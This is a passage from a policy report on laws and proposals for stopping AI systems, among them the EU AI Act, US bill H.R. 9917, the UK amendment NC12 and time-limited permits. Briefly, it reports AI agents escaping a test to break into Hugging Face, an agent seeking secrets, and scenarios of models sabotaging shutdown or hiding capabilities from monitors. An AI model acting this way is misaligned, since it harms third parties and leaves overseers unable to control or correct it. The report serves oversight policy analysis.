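| 14(4)(e) | Provider | Before the system goes on the market | Enable the deployer's staff to halt it safely | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 20 | Provider | It has reason to think the system breaks the Act's rules | Repair, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26(5) | Deployer | It has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Suspend use, and tell the provider and the regulator | December 2027 or August 2028 |
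| 79 | National regulator | The system presents a risk and breaks the rules | Order a repair, withdrawal or recall, then impose restrictions if the company fails to act | August 2026 |
| 82 | National regulator | A high-risk system follows the rules but still presents a risk | Order the company to remove the risk | August 2026 |
| 93 | European Commission | A general-purpose model needs corrective measures | Require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it | August 2026 |

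Article 14(4)(e), as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. They need this ability only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that a simple tool doesn't need a button. The provider may build the measure into the system or identify one for the deployer to carry out, so in some cases a page in the manual explaining how to shut the program down could be enough.

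The Act doesn't define a safe state, and Perez found no other instrument that specifies how an AI system should reach one. A harmonised standard could fill this gap. Companies that follow such a standard are legally presumed to comply with the rules it covers. European standards bodies have been drafting one on human oversight, but until a standard defines a safe state, each provider has to decide what the term means for its own product.

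Article 20 gives the provider several options, including withdrawal and recall. Withdrawal takes a system off the market, but customers who already have it may keep using it. A recall also covers those customers' systems, which are returned to the provider or taken out of service.

The provider's duty depends on whether the system breaks the rules, while the deployer's depends on whether it is dangerous. A deployer may therefore have to suspend a system that its provider can lawfully keep selling. Deployers also rely on the provider's instructions to know what to monitor, and Perez points out that the Act gives deployers no independent way to find risks that those instructions miss.

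The Act coordinates these parties mainly by specifying who must notify whom. It doesn't specify who must halt their part first, or require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. Responsibility can also move away from the company with the most control, because a business that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it becomes the provider. The original provider must normally supply information and technical access, but mainly for proving compliance. The Act doesn't require the original provider to help stop the system.

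### What the delay leaves uncovered

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and moved the date to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The rules for Annex I systems will apply from 2 August 2028. The postponement covers Articles 14, 20 and 26.

The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also contains a large exemption for older systems. The rules cover high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules begin only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. But a recruitment tool that a private employer starts using in November 2027 could stay outside the stop duties for as long as the employer keeps it. This gives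 providers a reason to release products before the deadline and avoid major redesigns afterwards, even ones that would improve safety.

The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's ordinary high-risk rules. A factory robot's emergency stop will therefore still fall under machinery law, which has more detailed standards.

Regulators' powers have applied since 2 August 2026, but they are of limited use against high-risk systems. Under Article 79, a regulator checks whether a risky system complies with the Act, but most of the rules for high-risk systems such as recruitment tools haven't taken effect yet. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are also postponed, so it is unclear whether a regulator could use Article 82 against these systems.

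Regulators can act more easily against prohibited systems. The Article 79 procedure covers them too, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex, an unofficial online copy of EU law. Since February 2025, the Act has banned employers' tools that infer workers' emotions from video, with narrow exceptions, so a regulator could act against such a tool today. If the EU finds one country's measure against a non-compliant system justified, every other member state must restrict the system as well.

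The Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The Office can order a withdrawal or recall and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily turnover, which would be up to €50,000 a day for a company that takes in €365 million a year. Before formally finding that a company has broken the rules, the Office must send it preliminary findings, which makes the process better suited to a persistent fault than to an emergency.

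Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" that a developer withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Perez explains that the request is binding in practice, because a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A request could stop a developer from serving a model in Europe, but it couldn't retrieve weights that people had already downloaded. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to restrict or withdraw models whose risks are unacceptable, but they decide for themselves which risks are unacceptable.

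### A recruitment tool that discriminates

Suppose the shop opens a warehouse in Lyon and buys a tool that ranks job applicants. Its provider released it in January 2028, after the new rules began. In March, the personnel manager compares equally qualified applicants and finds that the tool shortlisted 120 of 400 men but only 60 of 400 women. The stop would then proceed as follows:

1. The employee overseeing the tool can disregard its rankings and halt it.
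2. The shop must suspend the tool and, without undue delay, inform the provider and the regulator. Discrimination is enough to trigger this duty, because the Act counts a threat to fundamental rights as a risk.
3. If the provider has reason to think the tool breaks the Act, perhaps because nobody checked its training data for bias, it must immediately repair, disable, withdraw or recall it. It must also tell its other customers. If the discrimination amounts to a serious incident, the provider has at most 15 days to report it.
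4. The regulator evaluates the tool. If the tool breaks the rules, the regulator sets a deadline of no more than 15 working days for correcting, withdrawing or recalling it. If the provider misses the deadline, the regulator must restrict the tool or take it off the market itself.
5. If the tool complies with every rule but still discriminates, the regulator can use Article 82 to make the provider remove the risk.

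If the provider also developed the model inside the tool, the AI Office would normally handle the case against the provider, but the shop would still answer to the national regulator.

Other employers could keep using the tool until they learned of the problem. A notice from the provider would probably give them reason to suspend it, but a provider that disputed the shop's figures might not send one promptly. The shop needs people to read applications in the meantime, but the stop duties don't require it to keep a fallback.

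The process depends on somebody making the comparison. Mumtaz and colleagues examined 480 AI incidents and in 77.1 per cent of them found no evidence of the monitoring that the Act requires of providers. The monitoring duty had not yet taken effect, and companies may have monitored their systems without news reports mentioning it. Still, the figure suggests that many providers would have to change their practices before the duty to stop could work.

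Employers will also have to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. This could help outsiders notice a problem. Rejected applicants can complain to the regulator, but the regulator only has to take the complaint into account.

Suspending the tool doesn't help the women it has already rejected. They would need a remedy under discrimination law, which is already in force and applies regardless of when the provider released the tool. Perez cites a 2020 ruling in which an Italian court found that the delivery company Deliveroo's rider-ranking algorithm was discriminatory and had to be changed. If the shop had discovered the same problem in October 2026, it would have had to rely on laws such as discrimination law.

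### Emergency shutdown in Korea and Vietnam

Under Article 60(3) of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can ask a company that develops, uses or provides intelligent technology to activate an "emergency shutdown". The agency head must consider this necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, but doesn't have to prove that the company has broken a rule. The company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse.

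But a company can't activate a shutdown mechanism that it never built, and it might use the lack of one as its good cause for refusing. Article 60 lets the Minister of Science and ICT include emergency shutdown in a list of protective measures, but the minister can only recommend that companies adopt them. Perez also doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the government and no institution exists to coordinate it. An agent that only loses money wouldn't meet the test.

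Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, doesn't fill this gap. After an investigation, the minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation of its safety duties. The law mentions the older Act's emergency shutdown only to fund research into how such a shutdown might work.

According to Perez, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility for stopping AI systems more completely than any other national law. When a serious incident occurs, Article 12 requires developers and providers to promptly repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help with the repair. Government agencies can require a suspension or recall when necessary, without waiting to see whether the company acts.

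Article 12's weakness is that it applies only after a serious incident. Article 35 lets the authorities act on the risk of serious harm, but only against systems that were running before the law took effect. These systems have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. During this period, Vietnam can therefore act earlier against an old system than against a new one.

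### Rules that stop content or require a report

China's rules mostly concern the content AI services generate. The 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the cause, for example by further training the model. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the violation is serious.

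A second set of measures, for AI services that imitate human interaction, took effect in July 2026. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop providing the service, and keep the relevant records. Providers must also notify users before ending a service. These rules cover more of the stopping process than most, but they apply to companion chatbots and similar products, so they would be little help with an agent that issues refunds.

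Some provisions that look like stops apply to only one user and leave the model available to everyone else. For example, a Chinese technical document requires services to suspend a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day.

American state laws more often require developers to report an incident than to stop a model. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours. Both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. Neither law lets the officials who receive the report halt the model.

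Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots. These laws require operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and to refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Georgia, Connecticut and Washington also forbid operators to discourage users from taking a break. None of these laws requires the chatbot to end the conversation.

Among American laws specific to AI, California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026, comes closest to providing for an emergency stop. If a licensee modifies an AI system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out. The licensee must then stop using the system, and government lawyers can ask a court to enforce this. But the duty to revoke depends on labelling, so a system that can still label its output could do serious harm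 without triggering it.

### Seven of forty instruments

Perez examined forty AI governance instruments and found binding stop requirements in only seven: the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese measures, Vietnam's law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU AI Act, Korea's older law and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop a running AI system. The stop requirements in the other four apply to a service or its use.

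The proportion is low partly because of what he counted. Twelve of the 40 are international instruments, technical standards or corporate commitments, most of which have no legal force. The other 28 are national or regional instruments, and 13 of those are the chatbot statutes from the twelve states. Seven of the 28 contain a binding stop, or seven of 16 if the chatbot statutes count as one.

Perez also left out laws about activities that existed before AI, such as driving. Texas, for example, requires officials to suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict a company's authorisation if its automated vehicle isn't in safe condition. Governments therefore have more power to stop AI systems than the survey suggests, especially systems that, unlike a refund agent, need a permit.

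The gaps in the seven instruments are a stronger criticism than their number. None of them provides for stopping an agent at several points at once, and none covers the servers, processors or power supply it runs on. If a Korean official asked the shop to shut down its agent, the law wouldn't specify what should happen to refunds already in the payment company's queue.

The instruments also don't specify who can approve a restart or what evidence that person needs. Only China's record-keeping duty preserves anything when a system stops. The decision to stop usually depends on the company's own judgement, or on a regulator finding that the company broke a rule. Perez identifies only two risk-based triggers that a public body can assess for itself: imminent physical harm under Korea's Article 60, and serious harm under Vietnam's transitional rule.

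Someone outside the company who sees an AI system causing harm can at most complain, whereas an escalator passenger can press the stop button. Even a hospital or bank that uses a dangerous system can only suspend its own use and notify others.

### Older powers that work as stops

Governments can also stop AI systems with laws written for other purposes. The American directive of June 2026, for example, used export controls. Other stops have relied on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination laws, and each addressed a particular kind of wrong.

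European data-protection authorities can temporarily or permanently ban a company from processing personal data. In March 2023, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored access about four weeks later, after giving users more information and control over their data and adding an age check. Such an order can take effect quickly because most AI services need personal data to operate. But it wouldn't work against a dangerous system that processes no personal data, such as one controlling a pump.

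The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has required a company to delete its models. The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had misled users about facial recognition and kept photos after people deactivated their accounts. A 2021 settlement required the company to delete certain photos and facial data, along with the models and algorithms it had developed using its users' photos and videos. Deleting only the photos would have let Everalbum keep benefiting from them.

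A deletion order is more permanent than a suspension, but it is a poor emergency measure. The FTC must first investigate, then settle or win its case. The order binds only the company named in it and anyone acting with that company, so an independent business with its own copy may not have to delete it.

In another case, a settlement with the FTC in December 2023 barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The company had used it to identify suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches and was more likely to do so in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods, and staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers. Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them.

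Rite Aid had already stopped using the system in 2020, so the order mainly prevented the company from starting again. Unlike a sunset clause that ends permission to use AI, the order's time limit would end the ban. The settlement therefore set safeguards for any later use, including accuracy testing and a duty to stop if the company couldn't control the risks.

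## What would the proposed government shutdown powers add?

In 2024, two years before the emergencies of 2026, California tried to create a general duty to keep a shutdown ready. SB 1047 would have required developers, before they began training a large model, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown," according to the official summary reproduced by LegiPlex. Outside auditors would also have checked developers' safeguards, and a new state board would have overseen the most advanced models, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, although he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. The state's later law, SB 53, contains no shutdown power.

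### Which companies H.R. 9917 covers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would let the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, order large AI companies to shut down their systems. It would also require those companies to keep a working shutdown mechanism. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The company would carry out the shutdown itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that officials would have no direct control over the shutdown mechanism and no access to a developer's servers.

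The bill covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, a company would reach that threshold by running 20,000 chips for about 104 days. If the rental price later fell to $1, the same computing would cost $50 million, and the bill might no longer cover the model even though it would be just as dangerous.

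The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company's other income doesn't count. Read literally, this test exempts every new model for its first months. Fable 5, for example, had earned nothing in the year before its release. Officials could avoid this by treating a company's whole family of models as one covered technology, and the bill requires the department to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

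The online shop earns far too little from AI for the bill to cover it, but an order to the developer of the model behind its refund agent could still take that model away.

### What a covered company must be able to do

A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing answers
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the department considers risky
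- shut the system down

All four act on the developer's side, so the developer could comply fully with an order while the shop's program still sent refunds it had already scheduled.

The department must also consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. Anadolu reports that companies would have to be able to do some of these things, but the bill leaves the choice to the department. The bill therefore doesn't guarantee a backup, which would be among the most useful requirements for the shop.

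The binding rules are due 90 days after enactment, but the department has 180 days to publish its voluntary standards on how to shut a system down. Companies could therefore have to build the shutdown mechanism about three months before they receive the standards.

Shutdown powers are harder to apply to models with published weights, because a company can't switch off downloaded copies. When the department decides which companies are covered, it must consider how they make their weights available. Exempting companies that publish weights would leave out the models that are hardest to stop, but including them could mean demanding something they can't do. A rule that covered only the copies a company runs itself would be workable, but downloaded copies could keep running.

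### What would justify an order

The department could issue an order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut down
- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from the mechanisms that monitor it or shut it down
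- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

The damage threshold is high enough that the faulty refund agent, losing £8,000 a minute, would take about a week to reach it. The other three grounds for a shutdown have no threshold. The bill's examples of lost control include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission, and most people would want a quick response to either. But the general definition is much wider. An official could say that the Grok chatbot was pursuing an unintended goal when it kept returning to one political topic, and that would qualify even if nobody was hurt.

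The power is also narrower than its sponsors suggest, because the bill allows an emergency order only after an incident has happened. Their announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, says the power covers systems that can cause "catastrophic harm". A credible risk is enough for the milder measures that the department may ask companies to prepare.

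### From the order to the fine

Before issuing an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but doesn't need their agreement. The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company must carry it out "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where possible, and confirm that it has complied, which officials check by audit or inspection.

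Preservation is a real improvement on most of the laws in force. The confirmation and the check are new too.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill doesn't set an end date for the order or conditions for lifting it, so the order could be as open-ended as the letter that removed Fable. The Secretary must report to Congress but has no deadline for doing so.

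A company that breaks the rules could be fined up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaches connected with an emergency order. For a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, one day's fine of $20 million is about two weeks' income. A company that earns $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so it could defy the order, pay the maximum fine and still take in more than it paid. However, the department can also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, and an injunction would be harder than a fine to treat as a business expense.

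One clause could undo much of this by excusing a technical defect that leads to a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. Read literally, if an emergency order arrived and the shutdown mechanism turned out to be broken, the company could spend four weeks repairing it without owing anything. Congress probably meant to excuse small paperwork errors, and it could fix the clause by excluding emergency orders.

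### Would it have stopped the attack on Hugging Face?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. This may explain why the bill is poorly suited to the incident.

PYMNTS reports that OpenAI blamed a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not released. The bill might not cover the unreleased model, because it covers a company only for technology that the company offers to others and earns money from, and that model had no customers. Officials could apply the bill to it only by treating it as part of the same technology as OpenAI's commercial models.

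The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether this would exclude the attack, which began in one of OpenAI's own tests. The government would have a good argument that it wouldn't, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. OpenAI could reply that the words "other structured testing" have no such limit. Because an appeal doesn't suspend an order, this argument would matter more in court than in the first days after an order.

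Even if the department won both arguments, its order would have come too late to prevent the break-in. The department can only give orders to a company it can identify, and nobody connected the attack to OpenAI until 20 July, nine days after it began. Hugging Face had revoked the intruder's credentials by then.

An order on 20 July could still have been useful, because OpenAI didn't shut down the last version of the model until 29 July. The order would have required OpenAI to confirm that everything had stopped, and government inspectors could have looked for runs the company had missed. The duty to report within 15 days would not have hurried anyone, because the deadline would have been 4 August.

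The best opportunity came on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff saw agents scanning its internal network and let the test continue. Everything was still happening inside the company then, so the testing exclusion would have applied most clearly. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would decide which incidents, companies and models the law covers, but the published draft lets it redefine only the companies and the technology. To cover a case like this one, Congress would probably have to change the exclusion itself, for example by ending it as soon as a system leaves its test environment.

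### Where the American bills stand

On 26 November 2026, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If it doesn't, someone will have to reintroduce the bill. Lieu will then be in a better position, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and will control the House. The bill also has some Republican support beyond Moran. PolicyRisk (2026) lists Anna Paulina Luna of Florida among those who signed on in September.

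As introduced, a second bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting states keep stricter laws, but no new text has followed. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed.

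California's 16 November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, returns to shutdown powers. It proposes orders that take effect at once while a court reviews them, and it would limit officials to the least restrictive measure. Independent bodies would test companies' shutdown plans. H.R. 9917 also keeps an order in force during an appeal, but it requires the measure to be "proportionate", which gives officials more room than "least restrictive". If disabling one tool would end the danger, an official who suspended the whole model might meet the bill's standard but not the report's.

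Independent testing is the more important difference. Under H.R. 9917, officials check a shutdown only after ordering it, so they could discover too late that it doesn't work. A state law requiring independent tests might count as an outside audit requirement, so the original FRONTIER Act could block it.

### Britain's switch for data centres

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a shutdown power covering infrastructure operators. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) would have let ministers make regulations giving themselves "last-resort powers" over data centres. Eleven other MPs from several parties supported it, and the campaign group ControlAI worked with Sobel on the proposal (*UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*).

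| | H.R. 9917 | Amendment NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Large AI companies | Data-centre operators |
| What officials can order | Anything from suspending an account to shutting down the model | Shutdown of an AI system or a whole data centre |
| What justifies it | An incident that has already occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has contributed to a security or operational failure posing a catastrophic risk |
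| Practice beforehand | Not required | Regular emergency exercises |
| Report to the legislature | Required, with no deadline | Within seven days, followed if possible by a debate |
| Before a restart | Nothing specified | An incident report and measures to prevent a repeat |

The British text includes better planning for the stop. It requires drills, a secure channel for receiving the order, and a review before the data centre can resume. If an operator didn't comply, officials could close the premises or turn off the systems. The operator could then go to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or order compensation.

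NC12's main weakness is that closing a whole data centre may shut down more than necessary, and the clause doesn't require ministers to try a smaller measure first. It also would not have applied to OpenAI's test agents, even if they had been running in Britain, because it covers only AI systems available to many people in the country or to providers of essential services.

The Commons debated the bill on 16 June, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones then proposed a similar power in the Lords, calling it a "vital safety net", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government rejected the idea in September.

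Ministers tabled a milder amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it aims to establish how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets the amendment as a very broad power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Neither mentions a power to shut anything down.

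MPs debated the bill again in late November. Miller, in *Cyber security*, explains that its AI clause now lets the government gather information when somebody loses "oversight or control" of an agent, causing an incident. When asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write back. Reporting near misses remains voluntary. Miller's company found one of its agents trying to fetch secrets from live systems, but the clause wouldn't apply because the company's defences blocked the attempt.

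### Can a national switch reach the model?

According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government's main objection is that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agrees that a block would do little to protect people in Britain from a superintelligence built in the United States.

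The objection is strong against a switch that only blocks British users. NC12 could have done more by stopping a dangerous system running in a data centre near London, whoever its victims were, but it would have been useless against the same system running in Virginia.

H.R. 9917 is less exposed, because several of the leading developers are American. In *AI kill switch bill* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu argues that closed models, whose weights only the developer holds, are already breaking into other companies. Their developers can stop them. Nobody can stop models running on downloaded or stolen weights, so his reply doesn't cover those, but that is a poor reason to go without a switch for models that developers can stop.

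Some British critics worry instead about losing access to foreign AI systems. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* covers calls for British firms to rely less on foreign technology. When an American order removed Fable in June, British users lost it too, and a British shutdown power could not have restored their access.

### Could a government abuse it?

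The June order against Anthropic is a warning because critics could suspect that it was a punishment. An order under H.R. 9917 would also start with one politically appointed official, who would hear the first appeal.

The bill would probably not have allowed the June order. Nobody had died, Fable had not hidden anything or resisted a shutdown, and it was doing what its users asked. Fable also might not have met the revenue test. Under the bill, officials would have had to identify a covered incident, keep their response proportionate and explain themselves to Congress.

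These limits would apply only to orders made under H.R. 9917. The bill doesn't restrict export controls, so an official who couldn't meet its conditions could send another letter like the one in June. A bill meant to prevent abuse would have to make its own procedure the only route for an emergency shutdown, or apply the same safeguards to every other route. It would also need to define lost control more narrowly, perhaps by requiring a risk of serious harm.

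### What a shutdown could break

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the question of what happens to businesses that depend on a model when the government halts it. The bill requires the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, and requires the company to warn users where it can. A warning that arrives with the shutdown would do little to help a hospital whose triage software has just stopped. Tested backups for essential services would help more, and the department could require them under the bill as written.

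A legal minimum can also give false comfort, because customers of a company that has certified its kill switch may assume that the product is safe and neglect their own limits and fallbacks. Supporters quoted in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* say that no law guarantees that the biggest developers can shut a system down. They are right that an imperfect minimum can be better than none, but only if somebody tests it, and ISACA's poll suggests that many companies won't run tests unprompted.

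The loss of defensive tools is the hardest to plan for. The June order, for example, took Mythos 5 away from Anthropic's security partners. Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK* describes an open letter from 100 companies warning that cyberattacks run by AI will spread within months. If an attacker misuses a model in such an attack, the defenders may need the same model to respond. Shutting it down for everyone could help an attacker who has another model.

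H.R. 9917 allows a narrower order that suspends only certain accounts or patterns of use. That would work against an attacker with a known account if the developer could tell attackers from defenders. It would not work if the model were out of control, because the defenders' copies might behave the same way. The department could prepare for such an attack by keeping a list of defenders whose access should continue, like the one officials used to restore Mythos in June, but drawn up before the emergency.

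## How are permissions that expire designed, and do they work?

Governments already put end dates on some permissions to use AI, including permits for test systems, driverless vehicles and police cameras. How well an end date works depends on details that are easy to overlook. The online shop's board could approve its refund agent until 31 March without deciding who must argue for renewal, what happens if the board meets late, or who finishes the refunds in progress.

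### What to settle before the permission starts

BTW Media has proposed how the organisations that allocate Internet addresses could handle these details. Nobody has tested the proposal as a whole, but most of it also suits AI systems.

| Decision | Weak choice for the refund agent | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Three years, to match the supplier's contract | Six months at first, longer once the agent has a record |
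| What lapses | The board's approval | The approval and the payment credential |
| What renewal requires | A manager's statement that the shop still needs the agent | Errors, refunds and complaints, compared with figures from before the agent started |
| A late decision | The agent carries on until the next meeting | The agent drafts refunds and a person approves them |
| Winding down | Everything stops at midnight | The agent takes no new complaints in its last days, and staff finish the rest |

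The right length for a permission depends on how quickly the facts can change, how much harm the system can do and how easily someone can reverse that harm. If the board reviews a permission after only two weeks, it will have too little data and may renew for that reason alone. BTW Media suggests an early safety check, followed later by a decision on whether the measure's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

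Existing time limits vary widely. Many Australian regulations expire after ten years. Britain's temporary coronavirus powers came with status reports every two months and a parliamentary vote every six. In 2018 ICANN, which coordinates Internet domain names, adopted temporary rules on registration data that its board had to reaffirm every 90 days and could keep for no more than a year. The one-year limit mattered because a board can easily keep approving the same urgent recommendation every 90 days. BTW Media proposes that the time limit keep running even if someone reissues the measure under a new title.

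An end date can apply to a law, to a permit issued under it, or to the system's technical access. If the law lapses, nobody can issue new permits, whereas if one permit lapses, only its holder must stop. Neither lapse stops the software unless its technical access also ends, for example because a credential or chip licence expires.

Renewal is a test only if somebody recorded a starting point and a prediction that could prove wrong. One such prediction is that the agent will cut the average wait for a refund from six days to one, without refunding more than 5 per cent of orders. "The agent will improve customer service" is too vague to test. BTW Media puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue a measure, and doesn't accept staff's familiarity with it as evidence that it is necessary. The team that runs the agent can supply the figures, but someone else should decide whether to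 renew.

Regulators may decide late on a renewal for administrative reasons, such as a backlog. Under American administrative law, if a licence holder applies for renewal in time, the old licence generally stays in force until the agency decides. This is fair to a business that applied on time, but it also allows an agency to prolong a permission for years by doing nothing.

A board will also find it hard to refuse renewal if refusal would leave nobody to answer complaints, so BTW Media recommends rehearsing the expiry well before the date. Unlike an emergency, an expiry comes with notice, so the shop can stop sending the agent new complaints on 29 March, let it finish the old ones and then withdraw its credential.

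### Time limits in the EU AI Act

The AI Act contains three time limits on permissions for high-risk systems. They will matter mostly after December 2027, when the main rules for those systems begin to apply.

| Article | Permission | Longest term | What an extension requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Testing a system in real conditions before release | Six months, plus six more | Telling the regulator beforehand and explaining the need |
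| 44 | Certificate from an outside assessor | Four years for Annex III systems, five for Annex I | A reassessment |
| 46 | Exceptional use before the assessment is complete | No fixed number | Nothing specified |

Article 60 of the EU AI Act would let the provider of a recruitment tool test it on real applicants for six months. The regulator must approve the plan first, but if it doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan is approved by default unless national law provides otherwise. The provider can then extend the test for another six months by giving notice and reasons. A slow regulator therefore usually won't delay a test, and the main protection is the one-year limit.

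Article 60 also lets participants withdraw at any time and requires that the people in charge be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. If a serious incident occurs and the provider can't reduce the danger, it must suspend or end the test. The provider must also have a procedure for promptly recalling the system.

Article 44 puts a heavier burden on providers that want to continue, because a certificate can be extended only after a reassessment. But few systems will have a certificate, because providers of most Annex III systems, including recruitment tools, assess their own compliance. Expiry probably ends new sales without requiring existing customers to switch the system off.

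Article 46 lets a regulator authorise a system before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The authorisation lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues, so a slow assessment could prolong it. In an emergency, police or civil protection authorities can start using a system and request authorisation during or after its use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard all the results. This rule gives the authorities a stronger reason to be sure of their case than most end dates do, because most end dates let the user keep what the system has already produced.

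### American waivers and driverless vehicles

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which set minimum safeguards for federal agencies' "high-impact" AI, such as systems that help decide who receives a benefit. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system after assessing its risks. The officer must find that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The officer must also track waivers and can revoke one at any time. Waivers are controlled more by this supervision than by end dates, so they resemble permissions with a review clause.

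Federal computer systems, with or without AI, also need a security authorisation. A senior official accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf and can set a date for the authorisation to end. Agencies traditionally repeated the process about every three years. Guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology now lets the official drop the date if the agency monitors the system closely enough. Continuous monitoring suits software that changes every month, but without an end date the authorisation no longer stops automatically, and the system runs until an official decides otherwise.

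Time limits on driverless vehicles can apply to their production or to the services that use them. In 2020 the American vehicle-safety regulator exempted Nuro, which makes small delivery robots, from rules on equipment such as mirrors. The exemption lasted two years and covered at most 5,000 vehicles. It applied to production, so its expiry would not have taken existing robots off the road, and the cap on numbers did more than the date to limit the public's exposure. A company that applied to renew such an exemption at least 60 days before it expired could keep it until the regulator decided. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead limits the service, through permits for driverless taxis and buses that can last up to five years.

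### France's experiment with algorithmic cameras

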